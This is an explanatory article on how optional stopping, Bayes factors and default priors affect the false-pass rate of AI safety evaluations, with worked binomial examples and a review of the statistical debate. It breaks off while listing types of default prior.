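# Testing an AI model until it passes: optional stopping, Bayes factors and default priors in safety evaluations

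## What does it mean to test a model until it passes?

Optional stopping is the practice of deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the data so far. Statisticians have worried about it for decades, mostly in medicine, because an investigator who may stop whenever the results look good can sometimes get a favourable result just by collecting data until one appears. The same worry applies when a company tests an AI model before release. The company sends the model a batch of test prompts, counts the failures, and then either stops or runs more prompts. Statisticians call the rule for making that decision, stated or not, the stopping rule. The company might stop after 500 prompts, for example, or as soon as the results support the safety claim. A company that follows the second rule is testing the model until it passes.

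A safety evaluation might test the claim that a model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts of a certain kind, where a failure is something such as a usable answer to a dangerous request. The model passes when the evidence for this claim reaches the required level. A pass is false if the model's true failure rate is 1% or more.

A "true failure rate" is a rate over some population of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, so the score on the sample estimates the rate for that population. The calculations below also assume that the prompts are independent. Real test sets often violate this assumption. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the margin of error.

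### The statistical terms

A hypothesis is a statement about an unknown quantity, here the failure rate. The null hypothesis, which the developer hopes to reject, is that the rate is 1% or higher. The most important case is a rate of exactly 1%, called the boundary null, because a model with that rate is more likely to pass than one with a higher rate.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of results at least as favourable to the claim as the ones observed. For pass/fail data it comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of failures in n independent tests. In the procedure given by *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory manual on reliability testing, the tester computes the probability of seeing this many failures or fewer at the highest failure rate allowed, and rejects the null if that probability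 is at or below the chosen level, usually 5%. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the probability of n clean tests in a row, meaning tests on which the model shows no failure, is 0.99ⁿ. After 200 clean tests this probability is 13%, which is too high to pass, and it first drops below 5% at 299. *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide for industrial quality inspectors from Process Excellence Network, also gives the figure of 299.

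A developer can also allow for some failures in advance by running more tests. With the same method, a model passes if it has at most one failure in 473 tests, or at most two in 628.

The false-positive rate is the proportion of many repetitions in which a procedure would declare a claim supported when the null hypothesis is true. In a safety test, this is the chance of a false pass. Each of the three designs above keeps it at or below 5%, provided that the developer picks one design beforehand and sticks to it. If the true failure rate is 2%, the 299-test design gives a false pass about once in 400 attempts.

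Bayesian statistics assigns probabilities to hypotheses. A prior is the probability distribution over the unknown quantity before anyone sees the data, and the posterior is the distribution after updating on the data. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, each averaged over its prior. Suppose we compare the boundary null with the hypothesis that the rate lies between 0 and 1%, with every value equally likely. The probability of 299 clean tests is 0.0495 under the boundary null and 0.317 when averaged over the flat prior, so the Bayes factor is about 6.4 in favour of the safety claim. Posterior odds are prior odds times the Bayes factor, so a person who started at even odds would end at 6.4 to 1 in favour of the safety claim, or a probability of 86%.

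The same data have a p-value just under 0.05, which many people would misread as 95% certainty that the claim is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, lists this confusion first among its key points. The Bayesian figure also has a weakness, because it depends on the prior. If the safety hypothesis had instead spread its probability evenly over failure rates from 0 to 0.2%, the same 299 clean tests would give a Bayes factor of about 15.

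### Three practices under one name

"Testing until it passes" can describe three different things that a developer might do after a disappointing result.

The mildest way to test a model until it passes is to add tests. The developer runs more prompts without changing the model and counts every result from the first prompt to the last. Whether the reason for stopping affects what we can conclude from the complete data is an open question. Bayesians commonly answer that it does not, because the same data give the same Bayes factor under any stopping rule.

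A developer might instead discard the disappointing run, start again with fresh prompts, and report only the run that passed. Readers outside the company then cannot judge how much that run shows, because they do not know how many others came before it. The missing runs are evidence, but no method of analysis can account for them if they are not reported. In their account of study design, Patra and Jha distinguish this practice from the previous one. They classify repeated looks at the data as "monitoring" and the choice of what to report as "selection", and note that either can break a statistical guarantee by itself.

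The developer may also change the model (by retraining it, rewriting its instructions or tightening a filter) and test the new version. Developers should fix the faults they find, but the earlier results describe older versions, and the version that finally passes may be better or may have passed by chance. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, treat the closely related problem of choosing among settings of an already trained model, such as how much randomness it uses or where a safety threshold sits. They call a setting reliable if its true risk is below a stated limit. They point out that a setting can get the best measured score by chance, so the error control has to cover the whole set of selected settings.

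Strictly speaking, only the first practice, adding tests and keeping all the results, is optional stopping. It seems the most harmless, but it is enough to raise the false positive rate of an ordinary 5% test above 5%.

### How added tests defeat a 5% test

Suppose a model fails exactly 1% of the time, so that any pass is a false one. The developer plans to run 299 tests and pass the model if there are no failures. If there is a failure, the developer extends the run to 473 tests and allows one. If there are two failures by then, the developer extends it to 628 tests and allows two, and so on. Each of these limits, used alone, is a correct 5% test.

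The probability of passing at the first stage is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. To pass at the second stage, the model must have exactly one failure in the first 299 tests and none in the next 174, which has probability 299 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷², or 2.60%. To pass at the third stage, it must have exactly two failures in the first 473 tests, followed by 155 clean tests. At least one of the two failures must fall in the first 299 tests, since otherwise the model would already have passed. There are 96,577 ways to place the two failures, so the probability is 96,577 × 0.01² × 0.99⁶²⁶, or 1.79%. A model can pass at only one stage, so these probabilities can be added. The table extends the calculation by one stage and includes, for comparison, a model that should pass, with a true failure rate of 0.5%.

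| Tests so far | Failures allowed | Chance of a pass by this stage, true rate 1% | Chance of a pass by this stage, true rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% | 36% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% | 47% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% | 55% |

By the fourth stage, the developer's risk of a false pass is more than twice the advertised risk. Checking the p-value after every prompt would not increase it further, because within 773 tests the p-value can first drop to 5% only at these four points.

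The right-hand column shows much of the reason developers are tempted to keep testing. A model with half the permitted failure rate still fails the 299-test design nearly four times in five, so its developer has good reason to think that the result was bad luck and that more data would show this. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, written for experimental scientists, describes similar thinking among researchers who add participants and test again. They often believe that they are properly increasing the study's power, meaning its chance of detecting something real. This practice does increase power, but it also raises the false-positive rate.

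Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and a colleague named Rowe worked out the general pattern in 1969. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson later summarized such results in a two-page note that ordinary clinicians could follow. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, printed the figures in their now familiar form. The figures apply to two equally good treatments, compared at equal intervals as patients accumulate, with a test at the 5% significance level each time.

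| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

Simulations support the old figures. Patra and Jha simulated a two-group study with 100 looks and got false positives in 37.6% of runs. Much the same happens with pass/fail data. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) reports a simulation with two streams of results, both with a true rate of 10%. The error rate of Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, climbed quickly as the streams grew.

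The error rate rises more slowly in the AI example than in the classic table because the second verdict shares more of its data with the first. In Pocock's setting the second look comes when the sample has doubled, but in the running case it comes after only 58% more tests. How far the sample grows beyond its first possible stopping point is a better guide than the number of looks, which can mislead badly. A developer who checks after each of 773 prompts takes 773 looks, but the first 298 could not have ended in a pass whatever the results.

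The last row of the table does carry over. For a model sitting exactly at 1%, the gap between actual and expected failures, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating, and with enough tests it will eventually be large enough in the favourable direction for the model to pass. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on the experiments that websites run on their users, states the general result that a person who stops the first time the p-value falls below a fixed level is certain to declare an effect eventually, if the sample can grow without limit. The paper also checked finite samples and found that even a more careful policy, which also required the sample to look large enough, had more than double the nominal error rate at 10,000 observations.

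Whether repeated checking raises the error rate is disputed. According to *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023), an error rate belongs to a particular inference and depends on how many statistical tests are formally tied to that inference, not on how many the researcher ran. On that view, a developer who passes a model at test 473 and rests the claim on that check alone has made an inference with a 5% error rate. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of models with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass if they were checked only after 473 tests. But the people deciding whether to release a model want to know how many bad models get through, and in this example a model is released if it passes any one of several checks.

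### Why evaluators stop early anyway

The obvious remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and look at the result only after running them all. This may be good advice when prompts are cheap to run, but it is too expensive for much of current AI testing.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, calculates that a modest-sounding suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each, repeated five times, requires a million calls to one model. Tests of agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, cost far more per item. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, and that a single run of the GAIA benchmark with a frontier model costs up to $2,829. Pilditch notes that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation. At $200 a test, the 299-test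 design costs about $60,000, and it rejects most models with a failure rate of 0.5%. A fixed design that gave such a model an 80% chance of passing would need more than 1,900 tests and cost over $380,000.

*Optimal stopping*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive while rapid release cycles leave less time to run them. Some now take hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to Pilditch, slow testing also reduces safety because it leaves less time to fix whatever the tests find. Repeating a test long after its question is settled also uses money that could go towards investigating a rare and dangerous one.

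Medicine had this argument half a century ago. Pocock called it unethical and very inefficient to wait for every patient's result before drawing any conclusion about a cancer treatment, and his survey suggests that hardly anyone did wait. Of 40 trials, 34 had specified the number of patients beforehand, yet 33 had analysed their results along the way. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. A ban on interim analyses would have changed the protocols but probably not what researchers did. Pocock proposed allowing these analyses but setting a stricter significance level for each. With ten planned analyses, each must meet a level of about 1% to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. The number of analyses has to be decided in advance, which a developer facing an unpredictable series of failures may be unable to do.

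AI evaluators have begun to build early stopping into their tools. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes sampling each prompt until the estimated failure probability stabilizes, which typically took 20 to 50 samples. That may work for frequent failures, but a prompt that triggers a failure 1% of the time has a 61% chance of producing none in 50 samples, in which case the estimate would stay at zero and appear stable.

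The institute's own tool, optstop, halts when a Bayesian interval around the estimate becomes narrow enough or stops shrinking. In nine trial settings it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, with little change in the scores. This rule differs from "stop when the model passes" because an estimate can become precise whether the model does well or badly. The score can still affect when testing stops, though. Pilditch found that scores near the floor or ceiling reach the required precision sooner than middling ones, so a test with nearly clean results tends to end early. As a safeguard, when a measured success rate falls below 1%, as it would for a model that rarely manages a dangerous task, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is and so keeps sampling. None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard, because the lowest score among them was about 5%,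 but Pilditch tested it separately.

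## When does a Bayes factor ignore the stopping rule?

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, distinguish three claims that statisticians may be making when they call Bayes factors immune to optional stopping. Stopping-rule independence means that the same data give the same posterior odds whichever stopping rule produced them. Prior calibration means that, among many claims with posterior odds of 6 to 1, about six are true for every one that is false. This holds if the true parameter values come from the prior. The third claim is a limit on misleading evidence. If a hypothesis is true, the chance of ever seeing a Bayes factor of k or more against it is at most 1/k.

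All three are theorems, and each has a proof of a few lines when the number of tests is finite. Only the 1/k limit directly concerns how often a bad model will pass, and it has a restriction that matters greatly for safety claims.

The examples below again compare the boundary null of 1% with a safety claim that has a flat prior from 0 to 1%.

### The same data give the same odds

Suppose two developers each report 473 tests with one failure. One planned 473 tests from the start. The other planned 299, saw a failure and extended the run. An ordinary significance test gives different results for the two reports, because the chance of a false pass is 5% under the fixed plan and 7.6% under the plan with an extension. The Bayes factor is about 4.9 in favour of the safety claim in both cases.

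If the failure rate is θ, a particular sequence of one failure and 472 clean tests has probability θ(1 − θ)⁴⁷². Under the fixed plan, the failure could fall in any of 473 positions, so the probability of the reported result is 473 times this. Under the extended plan, the failure must fall among the first 299 tests, because 299 clean tests would have ended the run, so the multiplier is 299. Neither multiplier depends on θ, so each appears in both the numerator and denominator of its Bayes factor and cancels.

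Hendriksen and colleagues' general proof works the same way. The probability of seeing a sequence of results and then stopping is the probability of the sequence times the probability of stopping after it. If the developer decides purely on the results so far, the probability of stopping is 1 for any sequence that ends a run, whichever hypothesis is true. It therefore cancels, and the posterior odds depend only on the sequence. The decision can also involve chance. If the developer tosses a coin after each failure to decide whether to go on, the probability of stopping there is one half under both hypotheses, so it still cancels.

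This helps anyone reading a safety report whose authors do not explain why testing ended. Hendriksen and colleagues treat stopping-rule independence as a basic sanity check for that situation, since without it the reader could not calculate the odds. But it only means that both developers will calculate the same number, 4.9, and if their prior describes real models poorly, both will be wrong.

### Do the stated odds come true?

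An example with 20,000 hypothetical models illustrates prior calibration. Half have a failure rate of exactly 1%, and the other half have rates spread evenly between 0 and 1%. Developers test each model with the extension rule from the previous section and stop testing any that has not passed by test 628. The table gives the expected number of models that pass.

| Result at which the model passes | Passes among 10,000 models at exactly 1% | Passes among 10,000 models spread over 0–1% | Observed odds for the safety claim |
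|---|---|---|---|
| 299 tests, no failures | 495 | 3,170 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 473 tests, one failure | 260 | 1,268 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 628 tests, two failures | 179 | 741 | 4.1 to 1 |

In every row the observed odds equal the Bayes factor that the developer would calculate from the results. A reader who sees one failure in 473 tests and puts the odds at 4.9 to 1 is right, even though the developer kept testing only because of a disappointing result. Yet 934 of the 10,000 models at exactly 1% passed, the same inflated rate of 9.3% as before. Optional stopping can raise the false-positive rate without affecting calibration, because calibration concerns the share of passes that are false, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of bad models that pass.

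The proof uses the total probability of all the results at which testing can end with a Bayes factor of, say, 4.9. By definition, each of these results is 4.9 times as probable under the safety claim as under the null, so their total probability is also 4.9 times as large under the safety claim. A different stopping rule would change which results are included in the total, but not the ratio.

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated the same property by computer simulation in 2014. De Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated the simulation and describe it in detail. The data came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Under the null hypothesis the mean was zero, and under the alternative the computer drew a new mean for each run from a standard normal distribution. After n observations with average x̄, the Bayes factor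 for the alternative is

exp(n²x̄² / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1),

so ten observations that average 0.9 give about 12 to 1. Rouder generated 20,000 runs under each hypothesis, at first with ten observations apiece. He then grouped the runs by their posterior odds and counted how many in each group came from each hypothesis. If the odds mean what they should, runs with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for the null should come from the null 3.5 times as often as from the alternative. They did, up to simulation error. Rouder then let each run continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or the run had 25 observations, and the match was just as good.

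Optional stopping changed only how often each Bayes factor turned up. Etz, who summarised the study for readers new to Bayesian methods, explains that Rouder starts from an observed Bayes factor and asks which hypothesis it probably came from. People are misled because they naturally start by assuming that the null is true. They count the runs that end with strong evidence against it, find more of them under optional stopping, and conclude that the Bayes factor has gone wrong. Etz adds that Deng, Lu and Chen later proved what Rouder had simulated.

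The weak point is the assumption that the true failure rates follow the prior. In the table, the good models' rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1% because that is the prior. If they were all 0.9% instead, only 670 of the 10,000 good models would get through 299 clean tests, against the same 495 models at exactly 1%. The true odds would then be less than 1.4 to 1, but developers would still report 6.4 to 1.

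The guarantee is therefore only as credible as the prior. Someone who believes a prior should be willing to bet on it, so de Heide and Grünwald took a common default prior for a coin's bias and found a small bet that is favourable under it. They offered the bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior, and most declined. De Heide and Grünwald therefore also look for strong calibration, which requires stated odds to match observed odds when the true value is fixed at any plausible figure. In their simulations with default priors, strong calibration failed mildly at fixed sample sizes and much more seriously under optional stopping.

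### A limit on misleading evidence

When people say that nobody can cheat with a Bayes factor, they usually mean the 1/k bound. Suppose a model fails exactly 1% of the time, and its developer will pass it only at a Bayes factor of 20. The developer has at most a 5% chance of ever seeing that Bayes factor, however many tests they run. If they repeatedly checked a p-value instead, the chance of an eventual pass would be 100%.

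The proof starts with a list of every sequence of results at which the Bayes factor first reaches k. Each sequence is at least k times as probable under the safety claim as under the null. A run can produce at most one sequence on the list, because it reaches k for the first time only once. The sequences' probabilities under the safety claim therefore add up to at most 1, so their probabilities under the null add up to at most 1/k, whatever the length of the longest run.

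The protection requires more tests. With the flat prior, a run without failures needs 449 tests for the Bayes factor to reach 20, compared with 299 for the single 5% test.

Sanborn and Hills checked the bound in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* by simulating an experimenter who wants to show that a fair coin is biased. The experimenter checks the Bayes factor after every flip, stops as soon as it reaches 10 to 1 in favor of bias, and flips up to 100,000 times. The success rate stayed below 10%, as the bound requires. They also note that the bound assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and that the true one is simple, meaning that it specifies a single value for every unknown quantity.

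A safety null is usually composite rather than simple, because it covers every failure rate from 1% up, and for a composite null the 1/k bound holds only on average over its prior. As an artificial example, suppose the null allows just two failure rates, 10% with prior probability 0.9 and 1% with prior probability 0.1, while the safety claim keeps its flat prior. After 125 clean tests the Bayes factor for the safety claim is 20. A model that fails 10% of the time almost never gets that far, but a model that fails exactly 1% of the time does so in 28% of attempts. Averaged over the null's prior, the chance of a false pass at that point is only about 2.8%, which is within the bound of 1/20, or 5%. But a developer tests one model, and if its failure rate is 1%, the risk of a false pass is 28%. More testing would raise that risk, and the bound would allow it to be as high as 50%.

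Hendriksen and colleagues call this averaged guarantee "semi-frequentist". They also prove that for some composite nulls the guarantee holds for more than the average. The standard Bayesian t-test asks whether a mean is zero when the spread of the data is unknown, and with the right prior on the spread, the bound holds for every possible spread. This works because multiplying all the data by a constant changes the spread but not whether the mean is zero. The stopping rule must respect this symmetry too, as "stop at a Bayes factor of 20" does. Failure rates have no such symmetry, as de Heide and Grünwald note, so no prior can make the bound hold for every failure rate in this way.

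The bound also gives no protection when both hypotheses are false. Sanborn and Hills compared the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 75% of the time with the hypothesis that it lands heads 25% of the time, when the coin was fair. Each head multiplies the Bayes factor by three and each tail divides it by three, so a lead of three heads gives odds of 27 to 1. If a fair coin is flipped for long enough, the lead will eventually reach any size in either direction. Even with 20 to 200 flips, an experimenter could reach 100 to 1 for the preferred hypothesis more than half the time. When the coin landed heads 55% of the time, closer to the 75% hypothesis, an experimenter who favoured the 25% hypothesis could still get 10 to 1 for it in more than half of long experiments.

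The same thing can happen with failure rates. A developer might compare a rate of 0.1% with a rate of 2% and give no probability to anything in between. If the true rate is about 0.64%, the logarithm of the Bayes factor has no tendency to rise or fall, so the developer can eventually get as large a Bayes factor as they like in favor of either rate.

### The argument over stopping rules

Hendriksen and colleagues trace the idea that stopping rules should not affect conclusions to the British statistician George Barnard, who proposed it in the late 1940s. Dennis Lindley argued in 1957 that the conclusions of Bayesian tests do not depend on the stopping rule. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage told psychologists that they could properly collect data "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience".

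These authors established different results. According to de Heide and Grünwald, Lindley and Savage were writing about people who truly believe their priors, and whose posterior is therefore the same whatever the stopping rule. Lindley also claimed that a Bayesian's decisions would not be wrong on average, but that average is taken over the prior, as in Rouder's simulation. Edwards and his co-authors relied on the 1/k bound for a simple null. Later writers often cited these results as permission to use Bayes factors with optional stopping in general, including with default priors and composite nulls, which the original arguments do not cover.

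The modern dispute began when Erica Yu and colleagues studied how professional researchers decide to stop an experiment. They found that many researchers look at the results before deciding, and concluded that a Bayes factor from such data could not be interpreted. Sanborn and Hills took a more moderate view. They accepted that the Bayes factor is the correct measure of the evidence under any stopping rule, but showed that the choice of rule can greatly increase experimenters' chance of getting the evidence they want. In one of their simulations, a coin landed heads 55% of the time, and the experimenter stopped at 10-to-1 evidence or after 200 flips. The experimenter was more likely to find that evidence for a fair coin than for a biased one.

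Rouder replied that both groups were judging Bayesian statistics by a frequentist standard. They had fixed the truth and counted how often various Bayes factors appeared, when they should have fixed the Bayes factor and asked which hypothesis had produced it. In *Reply to Rouder (2014)*, Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014), writing with Yu's group, conceded that it was "clearly an overstatement" to say that such Bayes factors are not interpretable. They still thought that researchers should care how often misleading Bayes factors arise. They argued that strong results advance academic careers, so if everyone came to regard optional stopping as safe, researchers would look for the situations in which strong evidence is easiest to produce, and many of their findings would later not hold up.

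A company with a release date has the same kind of incentive, and probably a stronger one. Rouder is right about what posterior odds mean for someone who accepts the prior, but a regulator may not share the developer's prior and will want to know what happens when an unsafe model is tested. Hendriksen and colleagues suggest that stopping-rule independence and prior calibration may be enough for exploratory work. When the result settles a decision about money or health, as in the trial that decides whether a drug goes on sale, most researchers would want an error guarantee that holds for every possible value in the null. The decision to release a model is closer to the drug trial than to exploratory work.

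A separate worry is that a persistent experimenter could reason to a foregone conclusion, meaning that testing for long enough is certain to produce the desired verdict. Experimenters with an ordinary prior cannot themselves expect this. Before the data come in, the average of the possible posterior probabilities must equal the prior probability. So a person who gives a claim a 10% probability and plans to test until it reaches 90% should expect to succeed at most one time in nine, since a higher success rate would push the average above 10%.

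An onlooker who knows more than the experimenter may expect a quite different result from the one the experimenter expects. If the true effect is extremely small but not zero, the Bayes factor can be very likely to reach a high level in favour of "no effect" before it reverses direction. Sanborn and Hills cite Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, who showed in 1996 that even then the Bayes factor is not certain to reach that level.

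This reassurance does not hold for some improper priors, whose total probability is infinite instead of 1. Suppose the prior on the mean of a normal distribution is flat over the whole number line. The posterior probability that the mean is positive is then one minus the one-sided p-value. If the true mean is zero, an experimenter who keeps collecting data will eventually see this probability exceed any chosen level below 100%, just as with a p-value.

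Philosophers still disagree about what this implies. Steele (2013), in *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference*, argues that the Bayesian position is less odd than it looks, because interpreting a result is different from choosing a test. A Bayesian can disregard outcomes that did not happen when interpreting a result, but has to consider every possible outcome when choosing a test, and the stopping rule affects how likely each one is. Steele thinks this weakens the objection about persistent experimenters, and offers three explanations of why the objection feels compelling. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, a preprint, also holds that rational updating should not depend on when someone decides to stop.

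Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, argues against the view that stopping rules never matter to evidence. On that view, a very unreliable experiment can strongly confirm a hypothesis, and two experiments that differ greatly in reliability can count as equally good evidence. Steele's distinction is a good answer for a regulator who sets the testing procedure in advance. It helps much less when developers choose their own procedures and the regulator sees only the results, because nobody outside the company has had the chance to reject a bad test.

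### What has to be true for the stopping rule to drop out

The two developers who each had one failure in 473 tests got the same Bayes factor because they met four conditions, and real evaluations can easily violate any one of them.

They reported all their data, so θ(1 − θ)⁴⁷² is the probability of the whole record. If a developer had thrown away an earlier batch because it contained three failures, the formula would describe only the remaining data, and the missing failures would not affect the odds.

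A Bayes factor is unaffected by the stopping rule only if evaluators choose the prior before testing and don't let it depend on that rule. Some default priors don't meet this condition because they change with the planned sample size or other features of the design. Hendriksen and colleagues warn that with such priors the final odds depend on the stopping rule, and that calibration may not be well defined.

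The failure rate, θ, stayed the same throughout. The formula uses a single θ for every test from 1 to 473. Changing the model after test 299 or switching to easier prompts would give the later tests a different rate.

This condition is part of a broader assumption that the statistical model describes the data correctly, and the stopping rule can matter even to a convinced Bayesian when checking that assumption. Gelman (2014) writes that the stopping rule enters Bayesian analysis in two places, inference and model checking. To check a model, an analyst compares the data with what the model predicts for repeated runs, and those predictions depend on when the runs stop. For example, if a tester always stops at the first failure, every run will end in a failure. An analyst who thought the length was fixed in advance might take this as a sign that the AI model was getting worse.

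Finally, the developers decided when to stop by looking only at results that they went on to report. Stopping for a reason unconnected with the failure rate, such as a budget set in advance, would also have been harmless. Stopping is a problem when the reason for it carries information about the failure rate that is missing from the report, which is called informative stopping. Sanborn and Hills repeat an example from Edwards, Lindman and Savage, in which an observer sets out to count the lions drinking at a watering hole and has to leave because lions chase him away. His notes record no drinking lions, but his reason for leaving is good evidence that lions are nearby.

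A safety tester can do much the same thing with an accurate log. Suppose the tester has recorded 299 clean tests and plans to continue. A colleague then informally tries one more prompt of the same kind and gets a dangerous answer. The tester stops and reports the 299 clean tests. If the colleague's prompt had produced a harmless answer, the tester would have continued.

The reported results give a Bayes factor of 6.4 for the safety claim. But the probability of stopping at that moment was the failure rate, which is 1% under the boundary null and averages about 0.28% under the safety claim after 299 clean tests. This time the probability of stopping differs between the hypotheses, so it does not cancel. Multiplying the Bayes factor by the ratio of the two probabilities, about 0.28, reduces it to 1.8. This is also the Bayes factor for one failure in 300 tests, the full record of what the tester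 and the colleague saw. Readers can make this correction only if the tester tells them why testing stopped.

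## Which default priors do AI evaluations use?

Bayes factors seem to be rare in AI safety evaluations. Current advice to evaluators is mostly about error bars and confidence intervals. The author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a machine-learning paper, calls for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests to support the main claims, and does not mention Bayes factors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a statistics package for small evaluations. Its developers considered a fully Bayesian version but chose frequentist methods, although one of their recommendations for intervals is a Bayesian method. They add that it is normal in the field to report no uncertainty.

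Evaluators who do use Bayesian methods tend to report credible intervals. A 95% credible interval is a range with a 95% posterior probability of containing the unknown quantity. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends these intervals for comparing models' scores. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies Bayesian methods to several tests, including one that measures how often a model refuses harmful prompts, using 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set.

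Optional stopping is also a problem for evaluations that use credible intervals instead of Bayes factors. A developer who stops testing as soon as the whole interval lies below 1% is waiting for a favourable posterior, which depends on the prior.

### Priors on a pass rate

The simplest priors for pass/fail tests belong to the beta family. A Beta(a, b) prior acts roughly like a + b earlier tests, of which a were failures. After n real tests with f failures, the posterior mean of the failure rate is (a + f)/(a + b + n).

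The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. *Don't Pass@k* uses a generalisation of this prior that also handles graded answers, and lets evaluators include earlier evidence when they have good reason.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), makes a rate within one percentage point of 0 or 100% about ten times as probable as a rate within one point of 50%. Most Bayesians declined when de Heide and Grünwald offered them a bet that is favorable under this prior. They would have won 11 cents if the rate was within a point of either end and lost a dollar if it was within a point of 50%. For an AI model's failure rate, the extra probability near 0 may be realistic, but the prior puts just as much near 100%.

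Larger evaluations often use a hierarchical model, in which each prompt has its own failure rate and these rates come from a shared distribution. The estimate for a prompt with few results therefore also draws on results from the others. According to Pilditch, HiBayES, a framework that Lennart Luettgau and colleagues published in 2025, uses such a model to analyse finished evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's stopping tool, optstop, uses the same kind of model during testing. Optstop works with the logit of the rate, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which can be any number, and gives the group average a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Pilditch describes this prior as weakly informative because it favours neither high nor low scores.

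That description suits a benchmark on which models score between 5% and 95%, but not a rare failure, as the table shows. The figures for the logit-scale prior apply to a typical prompt.

| Prior on the failure rate | Probability of a rate below 1% | Probability of a rate between 5% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 90% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 6.4% | 71% |
| Normal(0, 1.5) on the logit scale | 0.1% | 95% |

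All three priors can be defended as neutral, but the probability they give to a failure rate below 1% varies by a factor of about 60. This difference matters a great deal when the safety claim is that the failure rate is below 1%.

### Priors in studies that compute Bayes factors

Two recent AI studies do compute Bayes factors. Both borrow the method from psychology, and neither is a safety evaluation.

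Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tested how well AI models can stand in for people in psychology experiments. They reran 12 published studies with simulated participants and used Bayes factors to judge whether the models showed the same effects as people. Most of their tests put a Cauchy prior on the effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, and half its probability lies within one scale unit of zero. For comparisons of two averages, they used the common default scale of 0.707, which means a real difference is assumed equally likely to be larger or smaller than 0.707 standard deviations. They used a scale of 0.5 for analysis of variance, which compares several averages, and a uniform prior for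 binomial tests.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changed the views of 815 people who read about it. They based the width of their prior on the size of effect they assumed would be meaningful. When they pooled the responses about the two technologies described, the Bayes factors favoured "no effect" for every outcome except one, which was inconclusive. A developer who wants to show that a new model is no less safe than the old one needs the same kind of conclusion.

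Both teams varied their priors and found that the results changed little. Liu and colleagues tried Cauchy scales from 0.5 to 1, and the ranking of the 40 combinations of model and instructions hardly changed. This is useful evidence about those rankings, but the original experiments had fixed the number of simulated participants, so it is little evidence about what would happen if someone stopped adding participants as soon as the Bayes factor looked good.

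Liu and colleagues also checked their results with the Gunel–Dickey priors, a default for tables of counts. A developer comparing two models might use such a table, with a row for each model and columns for failures and clean tests. There are four versions of the prior, and the right one depends on which totals the experimenter fixed in advance. If the developer gives each model 500 prompts, the row totals are fixed. If the developer keeps adding prompts until the answer is clear, no version fits well. De Heide and Grünwald chose the version for experiments with no fixed totals as the closest match. They simulated tests in which two groups either both had a rate of 50% or had rates of 45% and 55%. With 100 observations per group, the stated odds roughly matched the observed odds. Under optional stopping, the two no longer had even a roughly linear relation. The other versions gave very similar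 results.

Gunel and Dickey showed how to get the same final odds under every design. A person starts with one prior and derives each design's version from it by conditioning on whichever totals that design fixes. But knowing the totals can change the odds between the hypotheses before any results come in, so the same person cannot start from even odds under every design. Researchers who use the priors as defaults usually do start from even odds.

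### Four types of default prior

De Heide and Grünwald sort default priors by how they behave under optional stopping.

Type 0 priors cause no problems, but they apply only to certain nuisance quantities, which appear in both hypotheses and are not being tested. The standard example is an unknown standard deviation σ with a prior proportional to 1/σ. This prior has infinite total probability, but the stated odds match the observed odds whatever the true σ is. There is no type 0 prior for the quantity under test or for a failure rate.

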